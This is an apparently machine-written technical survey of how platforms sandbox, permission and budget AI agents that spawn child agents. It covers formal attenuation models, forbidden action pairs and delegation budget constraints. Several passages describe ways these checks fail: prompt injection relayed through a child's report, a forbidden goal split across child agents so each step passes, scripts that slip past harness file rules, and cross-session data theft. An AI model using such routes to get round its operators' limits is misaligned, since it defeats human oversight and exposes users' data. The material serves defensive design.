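# Sandboxing, tool registries and spend control for platforms that let agents spawn further agents

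## How an agent starts other agents, and what a platform has to control

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next action. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. On many platforms, an agent can also start another agent, which takes over part of the job and may start further agents. The platform's operator has to contain the code the agents run, decide which tools each agent may use, record what each one did, and keep the total cost under a limit.

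### The agent loop

Developers call the ordinary software around a model the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the layer that surrounds a model with tools, sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops. A tool is an operation the model can request by name with structured arguments, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model only produces text, and the harness, or a program it calls, carries out the requested operation.

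*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which an agent fixes failing tests in four turns. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports success. The accumulated text is the agent's context, and every model limits its length.

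### One spawn, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a web shop's code to report errors consistently. Three files need the change, one each for users, orders and products, and a fourth already does it properly. An agent could work through them one after another. It could also start three more agents, one per file, in these steps:

1. The parent agent emits a tool call. Its main argument is a task in plain language: rewrite the error handling in the orders file, copy the pattern from the authentication file, report what changed.
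2. The harness opens a new context for the child agent. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the parent's conversation normally stays out of it. The task text is the only thing the parent hands over, so any file path or earlier decision the child needs has to be in there. (A "fork", which copies the whole conversation, is the exception.)
3. The harness gives the child a model, a set of tools, a working directory and credentials. In Claude Code the child starts in the main conversation's directory and, unless someone narrows the list, with most of its tools. It can also share an open connection to an outside service, as Anthropic documents, and with it whatever login stands behind that connection.
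4. The child runs its own loop. It reads, edits and tests, and may start a child of its own to check the result.
5. The child's final message returns to the parent as the result of the tool call. Everything else the child read and did stays in the child's context.

The agent that the developer started is the root agent. The root and all its descendants form a spawn tree, in which each agent is linked to the agents it started. Depth is the number of levels below the root, and fan-out is the number of children one agent starts. In the web shop job, the tree has depth 1 and the root has a fan-out of 3.

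People have agents start other agents mainly to save time and keep contexts short. Three child agents can edit three files at once, and the parent receives three short reports instead of every line they read. A child that never saw the earlier discussion can also review the work without the assumptions made there. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) suggests delegating when a job requires exploring ten or more files or splits into three or more independent pieces. It advises against delegating small fixes or steps that depend on one another, and against having two agents edit the same file.

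Step 5 creates a security problem. A child may have read web pages or files that no person checked, and these may contain instructions that an outsider planted for an agent to follow, an attack called prompt injection. The child's report can then pass those instructions to a parent that has more access. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates the harness's own messages and marks what it finds. The scan does not judge whether the content is malicious, and Anthropic warns that it does not replace limits on what a child can reach.

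### Why the cost is hard to foresee

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Because each model call resends the history, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step sends 2,000 on its first call, 4,000 on its second and 60,000 on its thirtieth. With *a* tokens added per step over *n* steps, the total input is

*a* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

which for 2,000 tokens and 30 steps comes to 930,000. Twice as many steps would cost nearly four times as much, about 3.7 million. The same formula explains part of the appeal of child agents: three children taking ten steps each send 330,000 tokens between them, before the parent's own calls and the instructions each child has to load.

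Those are token counts before any discount. Providers can cache the computation for the unchanged part of a prompt and charge less for it. Bolin notes that with cache hits, the model's work grows linearly instead of quadratically. But a hit requires the new prompt to begin with an exact copy of the old one, so changing the list of tools mid-conversation causes a miss.

How much caching saves depends on the prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports on 2,700 coding attempts with Moonshot's Kimi K3, where the cache hit rate was 96.3%. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the bill. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had found that input accounted for most of the cost of eight other models, even with caching. A platform that budgets only in tokens will therefore misjudge its bill by an amount that depends on the model.

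The number of steps is uncertain too. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each of 500 real software problems. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30. The most expensive runs were no more accurate than those of moderate cost, and they contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Smékal measured a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost around 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the twofold difference Bai and colleagues found.

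Asking an agent to estimate its own usage helps only a little. The models that Bai and colleagues tested made predictions that correlated with actual usage at 0.39 at most, and all of them underestimated it. A trial run helps more. Smékal predicted an unseen task's cost from other tasks with a median error of 161%, and one trial run costing eleven cents cut the error to 36%. Even then, a budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in 90% of settings. These figures come from five tasks, four of which the model almost always solved, so harder work is likely to be less predictable.

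Both studies measured agents working alone. A spawn tree adds another unknown, the number of agents. If every agent above the bottom level starts *b* children and the tree has depth *d*, the total is

(*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

With fan-out 5 and depth 5, a tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents. At 30,000 tokens each, which is only five steps at the rate above, they send about 117 million tokens. This is an upper limit, since few trees will fill every branch, but small changes in fan-out or depth alter it greatly. Raising fan-out to 6 gives 9,331 agents, while keeping it at 5 and reducing depth to 4 gives 781. Anthropic writes that "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents", and no agent has to do anything unusual for the tree to get large. Each parent splits its task into a handful of parts, and the model decides when to split.

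### Four things to control

**Isolation** applies to the code an agent runs. To test its edit, the child working on the orders file has to run the shop's software, including any third-party packages it depends on. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Egress control is the part of sandboxing that limits which outside addresses or services the agent may contact, using a rule enforced outside the agent. Both reduce the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

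**Tool permissions** limit what an agent may ask for. An agent's permission scope is the set of tools, resources and kinds of data it may use. Under a rule called attenuation, a child agent's scope can't be wider than its parent's. Tools often come from outside the platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that programs called MCP servers use to offer tools to agents. A tool registry lists these tools with their descriptions, versions, publishers and addresses.

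A parent receives only the final message from each child, so the parent's history lacks nearly everything its children did, and the platform has to collect **traces** separately. A trace is the linked record of one whole run, and a span is the record of one operation within it. The trajectory is the ordered sequence of model calls, tool calls and results that an agent produced.

A **budget** is the total amount of tokens, calls, time or money allotted to one agent or a whole tree, and its cap is the point at which the platform refuses further use. Agents working in parallel can exceed the cap. If one dollar remains and three child agents all check the balance before any of them makes a sixty-cent call, all three pass the check and the tree overspends by eighty cents. With reservation and settlement, the platform avoids this by setting aside the largest expected cost before each call and replacing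 it with the actual cost afterwards.

A gap in one control can undo another. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. An agent that can't reach a file from its shell might still reach it through an MCP server that somebody connected for another purpose.

### Where a limit can take hold

A platform can place each of these controls at several points between the model and the outside world. One is a gateway, a service outside the agent that model calls or tool calls must pass through and that can refuse them. Another is the hypervisor, the software that isolates virtual machines on one computer from each other.

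| Place | What it can refuse | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing; it only changes what the model is likely to try | Whatever the model tries anyway |
| Harness | Tool calls, spawns, further turns | Side effects of a program that an approved command starts |
| Gateway | The model or tool calls that pass through it | Local actions, and traffic by any other route |
| Operating system or hypervisor | File access, connections and system calls by any process inside the boundary | Misuse of permitted access, such as an email to the wrong person |
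| Model provider | Model calls beyond an account's limits | Everything that tools do |

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows how controls in the harness differ from controls in the operating system. A rule against reading a certain file stops Claude Code's own file tools and the common shell commands it recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. An operating-system sandbox stops the script too, because all file requests go through the kernel. *ActPlane* (2026) builds on this point by attaching labels to data and processes inside the kernel, so that a rule still applies when the agent produces the forbidden effect through a subprocess.

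The lower layers also have gaps in what they can detect. A kernel can block a connection, but it can't detect that a task is on its 900th agent. The harness can track this, so it is the natural place to limit depth and fan-out. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that production harnesses set maximum step counts, recursion depths, cost ceilings and timeouts for this reason. The useful place to control spending is the point that every agent's model calls pass through, whether that is a shared harness or a gateway.

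### Why an instruction is not enforcement

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "do not start more than three helpers" or "never send email without approval". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that such an instruction only changes how likely the agent is to take each action. If the model still proposes the forbidden action, nothing blocks it. A policy checker that the agent must choose to call has the same weakness, because the agent may skip the call. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for rules of this kind that software could have enforced outright.

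Putting the policy in an agent's prompt can still greatly reduce forbidden calls. In the tests of *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), agents without the policy in their prompt made forbidden calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke them. With the policy in the prompt, the rate fell to roughly 15% on familiar domains and 13% on new ones, judging by the paper's comparison figures. That is still far too high for a spending limit or a customer database. Using a second model outside the agent to judge the calls does not solve the problem either. Three models used as guards without further training, two of them general-purpose, let through between 10% and 17%, and a guard trained for the job let through about 8%.

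A limit holds when ordinary code enforces it on a path the action cannot avoid. The system in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) works this way. If a successful prompt injection leads the agent to attempt a prohibited call, the agent receives a policy violation instead of a result. Its reasoning remains compromised, however, and it can still misuse whatever the policy allows.

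Prompts are still useful in two ways. They can express rules that have no exact definition for code to check, such as "don't flatter the user". They can also keep an agent from wasting turns on repeated attempts at something the platform blocks. Claude Code combines instructions with hard limits for Claude Opus 5, which delegates more readily than its predecessors. The standard prompt tells the model not to start child agents unless asked, and Anthropic advises developers to set hard limits as well, since the instruction "only steers Claude".

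### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can use formal models to prove that a rule such as attenuation holds throughout a tree of any size, provided the software follows the model. Platform documents describe what a vendor built into a given version. They are the best available source on defaults, but poor evidence of how those defaults behave under attack. Audits of tool registries count what publishers have put in them. Controlled experiments measure how often a limit fails for the tasks and attacks that the experimenters chose. Incident reports establish that a failure happened in real use, but seldom include the number of similar deployments that ran without one.

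## Formal models of permissions passed from parent to child

An agent's permission scope is a set, so attenuation is a statement about subsets. If *P* is everything the parent may use and *C* is everything the child may use, the rule requires

*C* ⊆ *P*

A platform can guarantee this by computing *C* from *P* and only ever crossing things off. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, describes a harness that does this with tools. When an agent starts a child, Metis takes the tools the parent can see, keeps those that two allowlists also contain, and removes whatever is on a denylist:

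child's tools = (parent's visible tools ∩ profile allowlist ∩ call-site allowlist) − profile denylist

A profile describes a kind of agent, such as an editor or a reviewer. The call-site allowlist belongs to one particular spawn. For the child that edits the orders file in the web shop, the calculation might look like this:

| Tool | Parent sees it | Profile allows it | Call site allows it | Profile denies it | Child gets it |
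|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| edit_file | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| run_tests | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| query_database | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| send_email | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| search_web | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| deploy_site | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The last row shows attenuation. Both allowlists contain deploy_site, but the child can't get it because the parent doesn't have it. Likewise, a grandchild's tools are a subset of the child's, and the same holds for each later generation. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this by induction for chains of any length, in a setting where packaged skills call other skills.

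The call-site list can only remove tools, so a parent under an attacker's influence gains nothing by adding deploy_site to it. However, the parent could omit the list. Metis treats a missing allowlist as permitting everything, so with no lists at all, the child receives every tool its parent sees. This still satisfies *C* ⊆ *P*, because attenuation prevents the child's scope from exceeding its parent's but doesn't narrow it unless someone writes a list.

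Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace delegated permissions to the capability systems that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966, in which authority is an unforgeable token that a program can hold, narrow and pass on. Macaroons, a later type of credential, let each holder add conditions before passing the credential on.

### Narrowing more than a list of tools

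Limiting an agent by tool name is coarse, because an agent with send_email can write to a colleague or to a stranger. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore compares five things before a parent can delegate: the purpose of the work, the labels on the data, the permitted operations, the destinations the data may reach, and the remaining delegation depth. The first four may stay the same or shrink. Depth must fall at every step, and an agent at depth zero can't delegate, so the check also limits how deep the tree can grow.

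In the paper's example, a parent agent may read, transform and transmit a confidential contract, and may send results to the user or to an internal destination. It can start a child agent for formatting that may only transform the contract and transmit results to the user. If the parent tries to give that child an external web address as a destination, the platform blocks this before the child receives any work.

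For such comparisons, the platform needs to know which of two scopes is narrower. This is easy for file paths, since everything in /shop/orders is also in /shop. It is harder for purposes, since it isn't obvious whether "summarise sales" is narrower than "prepare the quarterly report". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concedes that a general ordering of purposes remains specific to each domain, so somebody has to define it.

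### Scopes that carry prohibitions

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds prohibitions to the scope. A scope has four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*):

- *R* is the set of resources the agent may touch.
- *A* is the set of action types it may perform, such as reading or sending externally.
- *D* is the set of data classes it may handle, such as public or confidential.
- *X* is a set of forbidden pairs of action types.

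A child's scope is the "meet" of its parent's scope and the scope defined for its role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A child agent gets only the permissions that both its parent and its role allow, and it is bound by the prohibitions of both. Suppose the parent may read, write, send and pay, but may not combine reading with sending. The child's role allows reading, writing and sending, but forbids combining writing with sending. The child may then read, write and send, but both prohibitions apply, so once it has read or written anything, it can no longer send. A platform can apply several restrictions in any order, or apply one twice, without changing the result. Software outside the agents computes this combination, called the meet, so a child cannot drop a prohibition it inherited.

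The model also bounds damage. Each resource *r* has a harm score between 0 and 1, written blast(*r*), which reflects how many people or systems it affects, how hard the effect is to undo and how sensitive the data is. Each agent has a ceiling *β* on the total score it may use, of which it has already used *u*. Its maximal blast radius is the set of resources in its scope that still fit under the ceiling:

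BR = {*r* in *R* : blast(*r*) ≤ *β* − *u*}

Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer record, 0.78 for an external email and 0.88 for a production database. A parent with all five in scope, a ceiling of 1 and 0.2 already used has 0.8 left, so it can reach any of them except the database. By the paper's default, a child's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, which is 0.7 here. The child also inherits the 0.2 already used, so it has 0.5 left, enough for the calendar entry or the shared document.

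By the theorem, BR(child) ⊆ BR(parent) at every step of a chain. The proof starts from the fact that the meet can only shrink *R*. The child's ceiling is no higher than its parent's and its used amount is no lower, so its remainder, *β* − *u*, is no larger, and any resource that fits within it also fits within the parent's. The child's blast radius is the intersection of two sets, each contained in the parent's corresponding set, so it lies within the parent's blast radius. The same argument applies at every later step.

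If an attacker takes over an agent four levels down, the damage stays within that agent's scope and ceiling. It can be as great as the damage its parent could do, because the theorem allows the limit on damage to stay the same at every level. The inequality on used amounts also has to hold throughout the run. If the parent uses another 0.5 after the spawn, it has 0.3 left while the child still has 0.5, unless the platform keeps updating the child's figure.

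A bigger gap is that the theorem holds for each child separately but doesn't limit what siblings do in total. Three children with 0.5 left each could damage different shared documents for a total of 1.2, although their parent had only 0.8 left. Wei and Xiong similarly point out that two agents that may each buy one item will buy two. A limit on the whole tree needs one count that all the agents share.

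### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

An agent in the web shop may read confidential supplier contracts because it checks prices, and may send email because it answers customers. A checker that looks at each action separately approves reading a contract and then approves an email that contains it. In a spawn tree, different agents can take these two steps. One child reads the contract and reports the text to the parent, which passes it to another child to send, even though neither child holds both permissions.

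Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to two capabilities and a forbidden result that needs both. Each capability is safe alone but the two together are not, so checking them separately can't detect the danger. Spera acknowledges that security engineers have long known about attacks of this type. Some new designs are still exposed to them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes a checker that keeps no record between actions, and lists among its limitations that a planner could split a forbidden goal between itself and its child agents and have every piece approved.

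Muruaga's remedy is a record, kept outside the agents, of every action type used so far in the session. The platform refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. According to the composition theorem, no sequence of approved actions can then produce a prohibited outcome. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a prohibited outcome occurred. It required both actions of some forbidden pair. When an agent requested the second, the first was already on record, so the platform would have refused it.

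The theorem depends on three conditions:

- The list of forbidden combinations is complete. For every outcome the operator wants to prevent, *X* must contain at least one pair that the outcome can't do without. Removing a single pair let through about 40% of the data-theft attacks in one benchmark.
- The platform makes its checks one at a time. Otherwise one child's read and another's send could both pass before either is on record, in the same race that let three child agents overspend their last dollar.
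- The list stays fixed for the session. An operator may switch off a pair for a job that really does consist of reading a file and mailing it, but only before the session starts and beyond the reach of the model. The theorem then says nothing about that pair.

Some attacks need three steps and contain no forbidden pair. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, write its contents to a shared location and send that internally. Muruaga extends the list of forbidden pairs to ordered sequences of any length, with a similar proof, and these prohibitions can't be switched off. The record covers only one session, so an attacker who reads the file in one session and sends its contents in the next will succeed. The paper documents this limitation.

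### Attaching the limits to data

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach limits to pieces of data instead of agents. Every value that a tool reads or produces carries a permission set, which lists where the value may still go. (The paper calls it a "budget", but it has nothing to do with money.) An entry pairs an operation with a range, such as writing files under one directory or sending to one web address. Two rules govern the sets. When tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's permission set is

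*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

where Pass(*t*) is the most that the tool's description allows its outputs. And a call that writes, sends or executes something goes ahead only if every value that contributed to it has that operation in its permission set.

In the paper's main example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and tries to email the summary. The spreadsheet data may only be displayed to the user, while the web figures may be displayed or sent. The summary gets the intersection of these two permission sets, which is display only, so the user can see it but the email fails, even though the agent is allowed to use every tool involved.

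The paper proves that composition can't add a permission. If the platform allows a call, every original source of the data permitted that operation at the outset. The proof applies the argument behind attenuation to values. Every step intersects permissions, so a permission absent at the source can't appear later. The one deliberate exception is that an operator can issue a signed, single-use token that releases one particular piece of data for one particular call.

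Tracking is harder with a language model because anything in its context may have influenced any word it writes. ChainCaps therefore keeps one permission set for the whole context and narrows it with everything the agent reads. Once the agent reads the salary file, all its output is display-only, including sentences unrelated to salaries. Resetting the context between tasks cut the rate of wrongful blocks in a set of difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%.

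Both approaches stop an agent from reading a confidential file and then emailing it, but they differ in other cases. If Muruaga's list includes the pair "read, send externally", an agent that has read only a public price list can't email it, whereas ChainCaps allows the email. Some harmful combinations, such as creating a fake supplier and then paying it, move no restricted data, and only a list of forbidden pairs would stop them.

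ChainCaps would need an addition to handle a spawn tree. Its software sits between an agent and its MCP servers, but a child's final report reaches the parent through the harness. Unless the harness passes the child's permission set along with the report, the parent receives the salary figures with no limits attached.

### Who writes the lists

All of these models take their lists as given. A role's scope, a tool's description and the set of forbidden pairs come from a person or from another program, and intersection can't remove a permission that every list wrongly contains. In one comparison, ChainCaps stopped every attack when experts had written the tool descriptions, and 27% of them when the descriptions were naive.

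Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, shows how small errors add up. Suppose a catalogue has *M* confidential sources and each source's policy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them lets data out is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

With *p* at 8% and 60 independent sources, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 99.3%, although 92% of individual attacks would still fail. An attacker who can choose the source needs only one with a bad policy.

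Assuming that policy errors are independent overstates the chance of failure. Karunanithi had fifteen language models write such policies and found that the errors clustered, because a model that granted too much for one source tended to do so for others. Sixty policies therefore carried about as much risk as five independent ones, which lowers the chance of failure from 99.3% to 35%. However, when a catalogue with clustered errors does fail, it fails in more places. These results don't count against the ChainCaps rule, which blocked every tested attack when the policies were correct.

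It is also hard to know when Muruaga's list of forbidden pairs is complete. If an outcome needs one of two tools at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal combinations of tools to forbid. Grouping tools into action types avoids this, since one pair of types covers every tool of those types. The domains in the paper needed only three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences. But the grouping has to be right. In one benchmark, two tools for exporting data counted as "write", so a rule against reading and then sending externally missed them. The paper's completeness measure also covers only the outcomes that the list's author thought of.

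### When a child needs a tool nobody foresaw

A child may discover partway through a job that it needs a tool it doesn't have. If its parent has the tool, the parent can start another child whose list includes it. If no agent above the child has the tool, the child can't get it through attenuation, and somebody outside the tree must decide whether to grant it.

*ToolFence* (2026) turns a refused call into a pending proposal that records the exact arguments. The proposal grants nothing by itself. Only the trusted host program or a separate model acting as reviewer can approve it, so text returned by a tool cannot. If one of them approves, the agent receives a permission limited to the task and has to request the action again.

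Asking a person to approve every such request is unlikely to work well. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They propose that the owner set an outer envelope of permissions in advance. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow permissions inside the envelope for a limited time, using points. The more power it already holds, the more points it needs. Some combinations are forbidden however many points the agent has. One session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. An agent that has had any two of these can't get the third, even after giving back those permissions, and its child agents inherit that history. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa leave open how well the design would work.

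The attenuation theorems still hold with this kind of borrowing if the platform treats the envelope as the root agent's scope, because everything a child could acquire lies inside it. The guarantee is looser, however, because an operator working out the worst case has to assume the whole envelope rather than the baseline. The composition theorem also holds, provided that borrowing never removes a forbidden combination from the list.

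### From the model to running software

The proofs are short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in their assumptions. Wei and Xiong's proof of their own version of attenuation requires every grant to carry a signature that software verifies, and every effect to pass a checkpoint that applies the grant. The second requirement fails easily. The web shop child has lost send_email, but a test it runs could still send an email, much as the Python script gets past Claude Code's file rules. Yu describes the narrowing in Metis as weaker than process isolation for related reasons, since children share a host and may share a network, and Metis relies on each tool to declare its effects correctly. ChainCaps has the same gap when an agent writes a script and runs it later.

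Real agents often lack the checkpoint. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular open-source agents that run on users' own machines. All four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to disable the restrictions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes child agents that call tools with a credential identifying the harness but not the user, so the tool can't determine whose permissions should apply or how far the parent narrowed them.

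Proofs written by hand can also be wrong. Spera classes the problem of deciding whether a given combination is minimally unsafe as coNP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. But by the paper's own definitions, the problem looks easy to solve by running its fast reachability procedure once on the whole combination, then once with each member left out. The error does not affect the three-element result, but it is a reason to want computer-checked proofs. Muruaga's theorems have not been checked by computer. The accompanying code behaved as expected in 99 test chains of two to eight steps, but this is evidence only about that implementation.

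How much an attacker can misuse still depends on how tightly the user wrote the grant, even if the implementation is faithful. Wei and Xiong give the example of an agent permitted to send a summary to Alice. A planted instruction to copy in Bob fails because Bob is outside the grant. If the user had approved both recipients to save time, the same instruction would succeed.

Attenuation also happens only once, when the child is spawned. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, consider a parent that an attacker compromises after it has spawned its children. The children's credentials remain valid and their scopes are still subsets of the parent's, so every theorem above still holds while the children carry out the attacker's plan. They distinguish the maximum permissions a child was given, *D*, from those it may use at time *t*, *E*(*t*), and require *E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*. A security alert about any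 agent in the chain can then shrink *E*(*t*) for the agents above and below it, without affecting unrelated branches. The model relies on something else to raise the alert, and without one the children keep all their original permissions.

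## Formal models of budgets divided among nested agents

A parent agent can let three children read the same file without giving anything up, but once one child spends a dollar, no other agent can spend it. If the parent has $6 left and lets each child spend up to $6, each child's limit is within the parent's, as attenuation requires, but together the children can spend $18. A budget for a spawn tree therefore needs a rule that limits the children's combined spending.

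### The delegation constraint

Take any agent with a budget *B*. It spends *c* itself, on its own model calls and tools, and gives its *k* children budgets *B*₁ to *B*ₖ. The delegation constraint is

*c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ ≤ *B*

The constraint applies to each resource separately, so an agent with a token limit and a dollar limit has to satisfy it for both. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) uses six resources: loop iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents. A platform could add money as a seventh without changing the mathematics. Adding up the children's usage is too strict for elapsed time, since three children that run side by side for 60 seconds finish in 60 seconds but count as 180.

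Let *T* be the total that an agent and all its descendants spend. If every agent obeys the constraint, the root's *T* stays within the root's budget. Talluri and colleagues prove this by induction, working up from the agents that have no children.

1. An agent without children spends only *c*, and the constraint reduces to *c* ≤ *B*. Its total is therefore within its budget.
2. Now take an agent whose children all stay within their budgets, so that *T*₁ ≤ *B*₁ and so on. Then *T* = *c* + *T*₁ + … + *T*ₖ ≤ *c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ ≤ *B*.
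3. Step 2 applies to each level in turn until it reaches the root.

Suppose the root agent in the web shop job has $10. It keeps $2 and gives its three children $2.50 each, which commits $9.50 and leaves 50 cents unassigned. The child working on the orders file keeps 70 cents of its $2.50 and gives three children of its own 60 cents each. Whatever those three do, the orders branch can't cost more than $2.50. If the other two children also divide their shares three ways, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents and still can't spend more than $9.50.

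If a platform instead caps each agent separately at $2.50, the 13 agents may spend 13 × $2.50 = $32.50 in total, and each further spawn raises that total by $2.50. Under the same caps, the tree of 3,906 agents described earlier could spend $9,765.

The term *c*, the parent's own cost, is easy to forget. Without it, only the children's budgets would have to fit, so the root could give away all $10 and then spend $10 itself, and its children could do the same with their shares. Each level of the tree could spend the full amount, which makes $30 for a tree of depth 2. The written proof by Talluri and colleagues starts from this weaker rule, which doesn't give the result, and then adds the parent's own cost. But their example plan still uses the weaker rule. Its three children together receive 30 iterations and 100 calls, which is the root's entire budget, so the plan works only if the root makes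 no model calls. A parent that is itself an agent needs some budget left when its children finish, at least enough to read their reports.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Talluri and colleagues test the constraint on the planned tree before the first model call. The check visits each agent and each link once, so its running time is proportional to the plan's size. If a plan allocates $11 from a $10 budget, the platform rejects it before spending anything.

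The check depends on each agent's own spending, which nobody knows in advance. A plan can set an allotment, such as $2 for the root, but the harness then has to enforce it during the run. The paper's per-agent tracker compares an agent's usage with its whole budget, so it would let the root spend all $10. A second counter, for the whole group of agents, has to catch that.

The check also requires a plan made in advance. On many platforms, an agent decides partway through a job to start a child, so no earlier check can have included that child. The platform then has to repeat the check at every spawn, using the parent's remaining budget.

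### How large each share should be

The constraint limits the shares but doesn't set them. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, offer rules for that. Their contract is a tuple

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ)

which lists an agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and conditions for termination. A parent issues a contract to each child, and the children's resource limits may not add up to more than the parent's.

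The parent first holds back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, for coordination and unexpected costs. This does the job of *c* in the delegation constraint. The parent then divides the rest among *n* children in one of three ways:

- **Proportional:** child *j* receives *b*ⱼ = (*ω*ⱼ / Σ*ω*) × (*B* − reserve), where *ω*ⱼ is the estimated complexity of its task.
- **Equal:** every child receives *b*ⱼ = (*B* − reserve) / *n*. This suits tasks of unknown complexity.
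- **Negotiated:** the children request amounts and a coordinator decides, with caps so that no child can claim too much.

With $10 and a 10% reserve, the parent has $9 to hand out. An equal division gives three children $3 each. If the orders file looks twice as hard as each of the others, a proportional division gives $4.50 to that child and $2.25 to each of its siblings. The weights can only be as accurate as the estimates they are based on, and Bai and colleagues found that models predict their own usage poorly.

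Ye and Tan allow for bad estimates by returning unused money to a pool. At any time, the pool holds

reserve + Σ (*b*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ), summed over the children that have finished,

where *c*ⱼ is what child *j* spent. If one child finishes after using $1.20 of its $3, the pool grows from $1 to $2.80, and a child that runs short can draw on it. Timing limits the benefit. When the children run in parallel, the expensive one may reach its limit before the cheap ones have returned anything.

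The pool must receive only what the child didn't spend. If the full $3 came back each time, the parent could fund one child after another with the same $3, and total spending would have no limit. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness for agents that extend themselves, in which a child's budget is a loan. The harness rejects any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget, and the loan returns when the child retires. But the paper's budget bound covers only one batch of loans at a time, so it doesn't limit total spending across successive batches.

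### Split, shared and ancestor-charged budgets

Under a split budget, each child gets its own allowance, and the platform subtracts it from the parent's. The child can then spend without checking a shared record, even from another machine. The drawback is that children can't combine their allowances, so none of three children with 50 cents each can make a 60-cent call, although they have $1.50 between them. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reports a small test in which no child could afford its call when the budget was split three ways, but the same amount in a shared balance was enough for one call.

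With a shared ledger, every agent draws on a single balance. No money sits unused in one agent's budget while another runs out, but one busy child agent can take most of the balance. When Khan let four agents draw on the same five cents, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The ledger also has to check the balance and subtract the amount in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both spend the last dollar.

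*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime modelled on an operating system, charges each operation to the agent that performs it and to every ancestor of that agent. If a grandchild uses 1,000 tokens, they count against the grandchild, its parent and the root, and the runtime refuses the operation if it doesn't fit in all three accounts. The children's caps can therefore add up to more than their parent's budget without the total being overspent. A root with $10 could give three children caps of $5 each, but if two of them spent their full caps, the third would get nothing. This limits each branch and the whole tree without setting aside money that a branch may not use. It takes more bookkeeping, because a call four levels below the root has to update five accounts together, and every call in the tree has to update the root's.

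*AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, combines two of these designs. A child's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and everything the child spends also counts against the parent. Those debits have to come from the amount already set aside, or the parent would be charged twice. AESP also limits the tree to five levels by default and requires a person to sign the certificate and policy of each new agent.

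### Reservation and settlement

A platform can strictly enforce any of these budgets only if it accounts for each call before making it. Zhang distinguishes two ways to do this: a preflight check, which only tests whether the call would fit the budget, and a reservation, which deducts the amount from the balance until the call is over.

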